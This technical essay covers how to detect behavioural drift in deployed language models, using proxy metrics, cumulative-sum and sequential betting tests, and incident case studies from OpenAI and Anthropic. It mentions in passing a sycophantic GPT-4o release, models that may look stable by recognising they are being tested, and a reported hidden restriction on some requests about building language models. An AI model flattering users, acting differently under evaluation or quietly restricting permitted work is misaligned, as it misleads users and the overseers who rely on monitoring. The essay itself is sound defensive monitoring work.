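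An earlier experiment on 48 shorter maths tasks gave a similar result. When the model's own replies stayed in its context, the share of tasks solved fell by 21 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 29 for Mistral-7B. None of the three metrics had a detectable relationship with task failure, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.02. When Şenol later replayed these tasks as a sequence that switched from one condition to the other, accuracy fell while stability rose for two of the models and coherence rose for GPT-4o-mini.

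Şenol also set a formal test for early warning. A metric had to raise an alarm before accuracy did, keep false alarms at the calibrated rate, and do both in more than one model. No candidate passed. For example, a rule based on coherence flagged 11 of 18 Llama-3 70B conversations in which the questions changed in difficulty, but also 6 of 12 in which they did not.

The difficulty is partly that one conversation provides little data. In simulations, even a monitor given the correctness of each answer could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 0.5 in a single conversation. With 18 conversations pooled, it could detect a drop of 0.1. More data would not make stability a useful metric, because stability moved in the wrong direction.

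The study measures change within a conversation, not drift over weeks or months. The model's weights stayed the same, and only its context grew. Consistency or stability might behave differently when fine-tuning changes the weights. The models were also fairly small or old, the tasks had exact numerical answers, and Şenol had complete consistency and stability data for GPT-4o-mini only. Still, the results show that a proxy can show no problem during a severe failure. A team that relies on a proxy should regularly have people check a random sample of replies against the right answers, and it should drop the proxy if it stops tracking the accuracy they find.

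### When developers optimise the metric

A proxy that passes this check can fail later if developers start using it to decide what to release. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate updates and releases the one with the fewest harmful answers on the tracked probe set. On average the candidates are as harmful as the current model. Their true rates of harmful answers have a standard deviation $\sigma_B$ of 1 percentage point. Their measured rates also vary for reasons peculiar to the probe set, such as a candidate having learned to refuse one style of question, with a standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of 2 points. If both are normally distributed and independent, the real share of the measured improvement is on average

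$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_e^2}=\frac{1}{1+4}=0.2.$$

The best of 20 candidates would look about 4.2 points less harmful than the current model but would be only 0.8 points better. If the developer repeated this for five releases and the effects added up, the metric would fall by about 21 points and the true rate by about 4. The metric would also get a nearly perfect monotonicity score. Training directly on the probe questions or the judge's scores could widen the gap, because training can cover many more possibilities than a choice among 20 candidates.

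How quickly this happens in practice is uncertain. Zhang and Yang had models revise proposals for six rounds in response to a judge and found no moderate or large gains specific to that judge. But their experiment kept no shared memory between rounds, and six rounds of revision put much less pressure on a metric than training against it would. They also cite earlier work in which optimisation exploited imperfect proxies.

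A second probe set that the developers never see can reveal the problem. It should cover the same behaviour with different questions, and preferably use a different judge. In the example, the released model would improve by 4.2 points on the tracked set but by only about 0.8 on the hidden one. The developers must not use the hidden scores to choose between candidates, because that would cause the same problem on the hidden set.

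## When does real drift show no steady trend?

Scoring a metric on monotonicity assumes that the system does not recover. If the system does recover, an accurate metric reverses direction and can score badly. The assumption is safe for bearings, whose degradation Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa call irreversible, but AI models can recover when providers patch them, roll them back or retrain them. Coble and Hines let each system's operator decide how much weight to give monotonicity.

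The invented series below show five patterns of real change, without noise. The last column gives the rank correlation with time, ignoring its sign.

| Pattern | Readings (%) | Step counting | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps at updates | 5, 5, 5, 5, 8, 8, 8, 8, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Decline, then repair | 90, 87, 84, 81, 84, 87, 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of one group rising from 10 to 20 and another falling from 20 to 10 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 0 | undefined |
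| Score near its ceiling | 100, 100, 100, 99, 96, 82 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Fault that comes and goes | 90, 90, 86, 90, 89, 90, 85, 90 | 0 | 0.22 |

### Steps at updates

A model's weights and software change only at updates, so many metrics should move in jumps. Step counting gives these metrics low scores because it divides by all steps, including the flat ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in ChatGPT. If all five had raised a weekly metric and nothing else had moved it, the metric would have risen at five of 51 steps and scored 0.10. A year of weekly readings with only noise scores 0.07 on average.

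Rank correlation copes better, but a team that knows when the updates happened can test for a change at those dates. It compares the average reading before an update with the average after it. With $n_b$ readings before, $n_a$ after and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference has a standard error of

$$SE=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_b}+\frac{1}{n_a}}.$$

With 13 weekly readings on each side of a known change date and 3 points of noise, the standard error is 1.2 points and the minimum detectable drift is 3.3 points. A team that doesn't know the date has to test every possible one, and some date will usually show a difference by chance. The team therefore has to raise its threshold from 1.96 to roughly 3 standard errors, which raises the minimum detectable drift to about 4.5 points.

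This approach requires a complete log of changes, which customers rarely have, and waiting for enough readings after each update. Overlapping changes also make the dates less useful. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about its programming assistant to three separate changes. From March 4 to April 7, Anthropic set the default reasoning effort to medium instead of high, to reduce delays. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. From April 16 to April 20, a line in the system prompt limited the length of replies.

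The number of active problems therefore went 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. A metric that tracked it perfectly would have risen three times and fallen three times, giving it a monotonicity score of zero. Each change affected a different part of the traffic, and Anthropic writes that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

Anthropic introduced the length limit on the day it released a new model, Opus 4.7, so a drop in overall quality that day could have come from either. But the limit also applied to the older Opus 4.6, where the new model could not have caused a drop. Several weeks of earlier testing had shown no regression. Anthropic found the effect by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both models.

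The size of the drop may be part of the reason. Suppose 3% means three percentage points, and an evaluation gives each version 500 independent tasks with a success rate of 80%. Its minimum detectable drift is about 7 points, so it would usually miss the drop. Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. During a gradual rollout, a team can compare the old and new versions on the same days, so daily and weekly cycles affect both equally. But a gradual rollout also delays an update's improvements.

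### Damage followed by repair

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for only a few days. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A team that tested GPT-4o every Wednesday would have tested the old version on both April 23 and April 30.

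Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, raised no general concern. The small number of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. None of its deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

The A/B tests were a weak check on flattery because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

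For damage that comes and goes, a team can measure the distance from a fixed baseline:

$$D_t=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\frac{M_{j,t}-M_{j,0}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}.$$

Here $M_{j,t}$ is the reading of metric $j$ at time $t$, $M_{j,0}$ is its baseline, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of their difference in null tests. In the decline-and-repair series, the readings are 0, 3, 6, 9, 6, 3 and 0 points from the baseline, so $D$ peaks when the damage is greatest and returns to zero after the repair. Squaring the differences also prevents opposite changes from cancelling. If one group's rate rises by 10 points and another's falls by 10, and each $\sigma_j$ is 3 points, then $D$ is 4.7. If neither group had changed and their noise were independent, $D$ would exceed 2.4 about one time in 20.

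$D$ doesn't show direction, so the team still has to look at the separate differences to tell an improvement from a regression. Any error in the baseline affects every later comparison, so the baseline is worth measuring several times. Deliberate improvements also raise $D$, and eventually the team will want a new baseline. If it sets one at every release, small changes can accumulate. With a limit of 3 points per release, five releases could each move a metric by 2 points, or 10 in total, without breaching the limit. Comparing each release with the original baseline as well as the latest one avoids this, but the team then has to keep its old probe questions.

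### Opposite changes in an average

Developers sometimes improve one ability at the expense of another. In January 2026, Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* quoted Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. A metric that averaged writing and coding might have stayed level, much as the seven-behaviour average in Kaplan's first run hid two large falls.

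Averages over user groups can mislead too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case, in which its models developed a harmless habit of putting goblins and other creatures into their metaphors. The metric for this habit was accurate, but it rose, fell and rose again. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Mentions climbed further with GPT-5.4 and fell in mid-March 2026, when OpenAI withdrew an optional "Nerdy" personality. GPT-5.5 then used the words more often than GPT-5.4, even without that personality, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

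The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If those responses had fallen to the ordinary rate when OpenAI withdrew the personality, total mentions would have dropped by about two-thirds without any change in the model's weights. Someone watching only the total could have concluded that the model had largely recovered, although the other 97.5% of responses would have mentioned goblins as often as before.

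A separate series for each group avoids this error and can also detect smaller changes, because an overall average dilutes a change in one group just as it dilutes a change in one behaviour. If only a group with a share $s$ of responses changes, its own series has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the overall average by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}},$$

provided responses vary equally in all groups. For a group with 2.5% of responses, the factor is 6.3. When a change affects everyone equally, the overall average has the advantage by the same factor, so a team should keep both.

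Tracking separate series produces more false alarms. Five behaviours in each of eight groups make 40 series, and if nothing has changed, each round of tests at the 5% level will flag two of them on average. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% requires a threshold of about 3.2 standard errors, which raises the minimum detectable drift by 45%. Splitting the responses into eight equal groups also multiplies the noise in each series by 2.8. Together, these effects make the minimum detectable drift in each group about four times that of a single overall series.

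Customers often can't get separate figures. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an incident notice from October, reports only aggregate availability across all subscription tiers, models and error types.

### Scores near the ceiling

The ceiling series in the table gives the scores, as rounded percentages, for a steady decline in which the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of five at every reading. Over the first four readings the odds fall by a factor of 125, but the score drops by only one point. Vibration readings from bearings also tend to stay flat at first, and Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa treat that stretch as the healthy stage. A flat score near 100% may only mean that the questions are too easy.

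The effect of difficulty can be calculated. Suppose a model answers $n$ independent questions, each with a probability $p$ of being right, and its log-odds shift by a small amount $\delta$. The score moves by about $\delta\,p(1-p)$, and its noise is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\delta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

For the same small shift in log-odds, the ratio of drift to sampling error is five times as large at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0.99$. A probe set that starts at 99% would therefore need 25 times as many questions as one that starts at 50% to detect that shift. Kaplan's probes could detect a smaller drift in percentage points when the aligned rate started near 95%, but the same shift in log-odds also produces fewer points of drift there.

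A team can build a more sensitive probe set by running many questions several times and keeping those that the model gets right, say, 30% to 70% of the time. Some of these will be in that range by luck and will move out of it on the next run, which can look like drift. The team therefore has to take its baseline from a fresh run after choosing the questions. It also has to update the set over time, since a better model may soon answer nearly all of the questions correctly.

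The drawback is more serious for safety behaviour, because requests that a model refuses half the time are usually borderline, and a change in how it treats them may not predict how it treats dangerous requests. It makes sense for the team to keep a second set of plainly dangerous requests and investigate every failure, even though the score will stay near its ceiling. If a model recognises that it is being tested, any probe-based metric can look stable.

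### Faults that hit only some requests

An average can also stay level because a fault affects few requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first, on August 5, sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

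Two more bugs began on August 25 and 26. One made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. Anthropic fixed or rolled back the three bugs at different times in September, so the total damage rose and then fell in stages.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the degradation that users reported. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final result can miss the mistake. The evaluations were noisy, and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic now plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch faults such as misrouting.

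The first bug was hard to see in an average when it affected few requests. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, but for a rough calculation, suppose Claude solved 90% of tasks normally and 60% when the request went to the wrong server. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.24 percentage points, and detecting that takes about 250,000 independent tasks before the change and as many after it. When 16% are misrouted, the rate falls by 4.8 points, and about 700 tasks before and 700 after are enough.

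A team can detect drift from far fewer answers by counting a rare symptom. Suppose one English answer in 100,000 normally contains stray Thai or Chinese characters, and a bug raises this to one in 1,000. Among 10,000 answers, the team would expect ten such cases instead of 0.1. The metric's normal value is close to zero, but it still works because the bug multiplies the rate by 100. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. However, a team has to know which symptom to count, and Anthropic learned of this one from the bug itself.

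Probes can catch unknown symptoms if enough of them reach the faulty servers. When a fault hits a share $q$ of requests at random, the chance that $n$ separate probes all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 0.8%, a team needs about 370 probes for a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once, and more to recognise a pattern. Each probe also has to start a new session. Anthropic's routing usually sent follow-up messages to the same server as the first, so 370 questions in one conversation would have tested little more than one server.

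Random probing fails when a change affects only certain subjects. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic put hidden restrictions on some requests about building advanced language models during the first two days after it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. The company estimated that the restrictions affected about 0.03% of traffic. Even if every affected answer had gone from right to wrong, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.03 percentage points. To detect the change, a team would have needed probes on that subject.

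Looking for many small faults takes a lot of staff time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, October 2025) describes OpenAI's search for the cause of complaints about its coding assistant, Codex. The main product metrics had shown no problem. The team ran separate evaluations for each type of hardware, for successive versions of the software and for two months of prompt changes. It found several small faults and no single large one. The small faults included slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions.

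One of the causes could have produced a steady trend. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and the team found in evaluations that performance fell with each summary in a session. A growing share of sessions used this feature, so average performance could have declined gradually even if the model had not changed.

For this search, OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to investigate possible causes full-time for a week, and staff sorted through more than 100 user reports a day. OpenAI then set up a permanent team for the work. The search, like Anthropic's two investigations, began with complaints, so we can learn little from these cases about how often models drift in ways that users do not notice.

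## Which metric raises the alarm soonest?

OpenAI and Anthropic began their searches only after users had complained. A metric is most useful if it raises the alarm before users complain, so the detection delay, the time between the start of a drift and the alarm, is a separate criterion. Delays are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, because a team can make any metric react sooner by lowering its threshold and accepting more false alarms. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes monitoring a language model as reducing each interaction to a score, setting a threshold that limits false alarms, and trying to keep the delay short.

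The shape scores don't measure delay. Suppose one metric falls by a point a week for 13 weeks and then stays level, while another stays level for 13 weeks and then falls at the same rate. Both score 0.5 on step counting and have the same correlation with time. With 3 points of noise and the alarm rule described next, the first would raise the alarm in week 7 and the second in week 20. Raju's three distances likewise had nearly equal correlations with accuracy loss but crossed the same threshold at different noise levels.

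### The cumulative sum rule

The simplest alarm goes off when a single reading falls too far below the baseline. Slow drift takes a long time to trigger it, because each reading counts only by itself. The cumulative sum rule, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the shortfalls instead:

$$C_t=\max\big(0,\;C_{t-1}+(\mu_0-x_t)-k\big),\qquad\text{alarm when } C_t>h.$$

Here $x_t$ is the reading at time $t$ and $\mu_0$ is the baseline. The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary noise from adding up, and the sum never goes below zero, so earlier good readings can't offset a later decline. Quality engineers set $k$ to half the smallest shift they want to detect quickly, and choose $h$ to give an acceptable average time between false alarms (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*).

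Suppose a model's accuracy on a probe set falls by 0.5 points a week, with noise of $\sigma=3$ points. A common choice for CUSUM is an allowance of $k=\sigma/2=1.5$ and an alarm threshold of $h=5\sigma=15$. Ignoring noise in the readings, the shortfall is at most 1.5 points in the first three weeks, so the sum stays at zero. It then grows by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, reaching 14 in week 10 and 18 in week 11, when the alarm goes off. A $3\sigma$ limit on single readings would not trigger an alarm until week 18, when the shortfall reached 9 points.

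Now suppose the team also tracks how often the model uses the requested format. This metric falls by 0.25 points a week, but its noise is 1 point, so $k=0.5$ and $h=5$. The sum reaches 3.75 in week 7 and passes $h$ in week 8, at 5.25. Format compliance therefore raises the alarm three weeks before accuracy, although it falls half as fast.

For a steady drift of $b$ points per reading, the alarm comes after about

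$$t\approx\frac{k}{b}+\sqrt{\frac{2h}{b}}=\frac{\sigma}{2b}+\sqrt{\frac{10\,\sigma}{b}}$$

readings. Only the ratio of slope to noise matters. Halving the noise in the accuracy readings would bring the alarm forward from week 11 to week 7, and so would doubling the slope.

### What random noise changes

Real readings scatter around the trend, so the alarm week varies. The table gives averages for independent, normally distributed noise.

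| Metric | Slope ÷ noise | Cumulative sum, no noise | Cumulative sum, average with noise | Single reading, no noise | Single reading, average with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 13 |
| Format compliance | 0.25 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 9 |

Noise makes the single-reading alarm go off several weeks earlier because one unlucky reading is enough to trigger it. The cumulative sum alarm moves forward by less, so its lead over accuracy shrinks from seven weeks to about three, though it still comes first. The timing for any one model is uncertain, with the accuracy alarm coming between weeks 7 and 12 about five times in six.

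The cumulative sum detects drift sooner than the single-reading limit without raising more false alarms. When there is no drift, it gives a false alarm about once in 930 readings, compared with once in 740 for the single-reading limit. With weekly readings, that is roughly one every 18 years, compared with one every 14.

For a sudden shift of known size, Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay than the cumulative sum. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives a bound on that delay. For a shift of $\delta$ in normally distributed readings, it is approximately

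$$\text{delay}\le\frac{2\sigma^2\ln A}{\delta^2},$$

where $A$ is the average number of readings between false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer, from one in 1,000 readings to one in 10,000, lengthens this bound by only a third. Halving the noise cuts it to a quarter. Choosing a better metric can therefore save far more time than adjusting the threshold.

An experiment in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) supports this on a much shorter timescale. It looks for the point within a reply where a language model starts making things up, and sets every detector to the same false-alarm rate before comparing delays. Replacing a simple scoring model with a more flexible one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and accumulating the scores over time cut it by another 4.5.

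### Comparing delays fairly

A slow metric can look fast if its average detection delay leaves out the drifts it missed. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing the fairness of clinical risk models, applied a cumulative sum to the gap between two groups of patients, with thresholds of 4σ, 6σ and 8σ. Each threshold missed the drift in at least one of the 48 runs. An average over only the detected runs therefore understates the delay caused by a strict threshold. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* avoids this by counting a miss as the longest possible delay. A monitoring team could do the same, or report the share of drifts that each metric detects within, say, 12 weeks.

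Thresholds also have to suit the model. Şenol applied a cumulative sum rule developed on GPT-4o-mini to two other models without changing it. The rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A team that wants to compare detection delays across models therefore needs to run null tests on each one.

### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary statistical test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the team runs it once. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated on an endless stream of data. Li measured this effect with a rolling test that compares a judge model's recent scores with human ones. When the test was rerun at the 5% level after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

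Sequential tests allow constant checking. Many of them work like a gambler who bets that the model has changed. If it hasn't, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large fortune is evidence of change. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give the same prompts to a baseline model and the current one, score both replies for a behaviour such as toxicity, and update the gambler's wealth:

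$$W_t=W_{t-1}\cdot\frac{1+\phi(s_t)-\phi(s'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

The scores for the baseline and current replies are $s_t$ and $s'_t$, and $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how the two sets of scores differ. Wealth starts at 1, and the test raises the alarm when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the two models that the team will accept. If the true difference is within this tolerance, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most $\alpha$. The cumulative sum makes false alarms rare but doesn't limit the probability of ever raising one in this way.

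To test this, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred, for checkpoints further from the original. When they compared each unchanged model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

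They also added random noise to the toxicity scores. The test eventually detected about as many of the changed models as before, but it needed more prompts. A noisy scorer can therefore delay a monitoring team's alarm by weeks and still look just as good in a study that counts only final detections.

They suggest setting the tolerance to a difference that the team already considers harmless. In one experiment, they set it to 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. All five versions of Llama 3 they had trained on unrelated tasks exceeded it. In another, they set the tolerance to the change in translation quality that adding examples to the prompt would cause. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23, a multilingual model that translates better, after about 100 prompts in nearly every run. However, the estimated distance depends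 on the amount of data. For two of the toxicity checkpoints, it kept rising until the dataset ran out, so a tolerance estimated from a few hundred prompts may be too strict for a test that uses thousands.

These experiments compare two fixed models, which is easier than following a gradual drift. A long period without detectable drift can also delay the alarm. While the network detects no difference, each prompt multiplies the wealth by $e^{-\epsilon}$. After 1,000 such prompts at a tolerance of 0.0038, the wealth has fallen to about 0.02 and must grow about 900-fold to reach 20.

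One remedy is to restart the test regularly. *What Changed?* (2026), a comparison of drift detectors, uses a restarted version but warns that a guarantee on false alarms covers only one stretch of monitoring. After each alarm and restart, the team has to divide its error budget further, for example by allowing 2.5% for the first stretch and 1.25% for the next. The betting test in that comparison raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect drift.

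In Li's experiments, a betting test was faster than the Page–Hinkley test, which is the cumulative sum under the name used in drift-detection software. Li calibrated the Page–Hinkley test on unchanged streams. It kept false alarms rare but caught a slightly more lenient judge in only 8% of runs, compared with 97% for the betting test. On a second dataset, the rates were 40% and 83%. These results don't contradict Moustakides's proof, which assumes that the size of the shift is known in advance. Li's changes were sudden, so the ranking could differ for slow drift.

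The guarantees of sequential detectors hold only if the data fit their assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested such detectors on real forecast streams, and one family raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold. The paper proposes running the detector on clean data first and reporting how often it fires. For a language model whose scores follow daily or weekly cycles, this means running the detector on a fixed version of the model for several weeks.

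### Baselines that move

The worked examples kept the baseline $\mu_0$ fixed. According to Franck and colleagues, quality engineers set the baseline from a target or a preliminary set of readings, whereas work on drift detection in machine learning mostly uses the average of all readings so far. That average includes the current reading, so it falls as the readings drift down. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt prove in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that a baseline computed from a moving window eventually adjusts to any lasting shift, and they note that cumulative sums have the same weakness.

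With steady drift and a baseline averaged over the previous $w$ readings, the shortfall settles at

$$\frac{b\,(w+1)}{2}.$$

If accuracy falls by 0.5 points a week and the baseline is the average of the last four weeks, the shortfall never exceeds 1.25 points. That is less than the allowance of 1.5, so without noise the alarm would never go off. A 26-week window full of stable readings when the drift began would delay the alarm by only one week, to week 12.

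A fixed baseline avoids this but has to be accurate. Averaging nine readings that each have a standard deviation of 3 points gives a baseline with a standard error of 1 point. If the baseline is 1 point too high, the average interval between false alarms drops from about 930 readings to about 86. The team should reset the baseline manually, and only after changes it has reviewed, to limit how much drift the new baseline absorbs.

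### Many metrics at once

Tracking more metrics raises the chance of including one that reacts early, but every metric adds false alarms. With the settings above, a team running separate cumulative sums on 40 independent metrics will get a false alarm about every 23 weeks, instead of every 18 years with one metric. Raising $h$ from $5\sigma$ to about $8.7\sigma$ restores the original rate and delays the accuracy alarm by only two weeks, from week 11 to week 13.

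Li's monitor tracks five qualities of a chatbot's answers on six topics, so it runs 30 tests. To keep the overall error rate at 10%, each test has to reach a wealth of 300, instead of the 10 that a single test would need. Wealth grows roughly exponentially once a drift is present, so reaching 300 takes about 2.5 times as long as reaching 10. Pooling the topics would need fewer tests, but when Li made one quality slightly worse on one topic, the pooled version never detected the change.

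Richter and colleagues also suggest giving all the behaviour scores to one network and running a single test, so that a monitoring team doesn't have to divide its error budget among several tests. But an alarm wouldn't show which behaviour had changed, and the test allows only one tolerance for all of them. A team that would accept some change in style but none in harmful advice still needs separate tests.

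### Labels that arrive late

A metric's delay includes the time a team waits for the data needed to compute it, and correct answers may arrive long after the model's output. A hospital can't score a prediction of whether a patient will die within 30 days until the 30 days have passed. In the earlier example, if human reviewers took four weeks to grade the replies for format compliance, that metric's alarm would come in week 12 instead of week 8, a week after the accuracy alarm.

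Guan and colleagues distinguish monitoring with labels, which compares accuracy with its level at validation, from monitoring without labels, which tracks properties of the outputs, such as how confident the model is or how often it predicts each class. Metrics that don't need labels are available immediately, but they can stay steady while accuracy collapses, as happened in Şenol's conversations. The two kinds work better together. A team can let the unlabelled metric trigger an urgent review of a small sample, then use the delayed labels to check whether its alarms were right.

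### Dividing a fixed budget

The log-probability distance that Chauvin and colleagues use is cheap to measure, so it can be checked often. For services that don't return log probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model picks. The method finds these prompts by sending many random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different answers. It costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the output text.

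These methods detect almost any change, including harmless ones, so a team can use them to decide when to run an expensive probe set, but not to replace it. Li tested a similar arrangement in which a cheap judge scores every answer and a more expensive judge also scores a share of them, which grows as evidence of drift builds up. This cost 21% to 28% as much as having the expensive judge score everything, but took longer to detect drift.

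A team with one probe set has to choose between more questions per reading and more frequent readings. Let $N$ be the number of questions it can afford in four weeks and $m$ the number of readings it divides them into. The noise in the four-week average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}+\frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

The first term comes from randomness in individual answers, which has variance $v$. The second comes from anything that shifts a whole reading, such as the server or the time of day, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of those shifts. The table assumes 400 questions, a success rate of 90% and $\tau=2$ points.

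| Schedule over four weeks | Noise from answers | Shared noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reading of 400 questions | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 readings of 100 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 28 readings of about 14 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 1.55 |

Spreading the same questions over four weekly readings reduces the noise more than doubling the questions in a single reading would (2.26 points). It also shortens the wait for the next reading after a sudden change. Going from weekly to daily readings helps much less, and may not help at all if the shared noise persists for days. If each reading requires fixed setup work, such as briefing human graders, weekly readings are probably frequent enough.

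Extra questions help most when there is little shared noise. At 100 questions a week, the noise from the answers alone is 3 points, as in the accuracy example. Without shared noise, quadrupling the questions would move the alarm from week 11 to week 7. With 2 points of shared noise in every reading, it would move the alarm only from week 12 to week 10.

When a team splits a 400-question probe set into four sets of 100, it should either ask the same set every week or make the sets equally difficult. If it rotates through sets of different difficulty, the score will rise and fall in a four-week cycle even if the model hasn't changed. Repeating the same 100 questions avoids this but misses any drift that only the other 300 would reveal.
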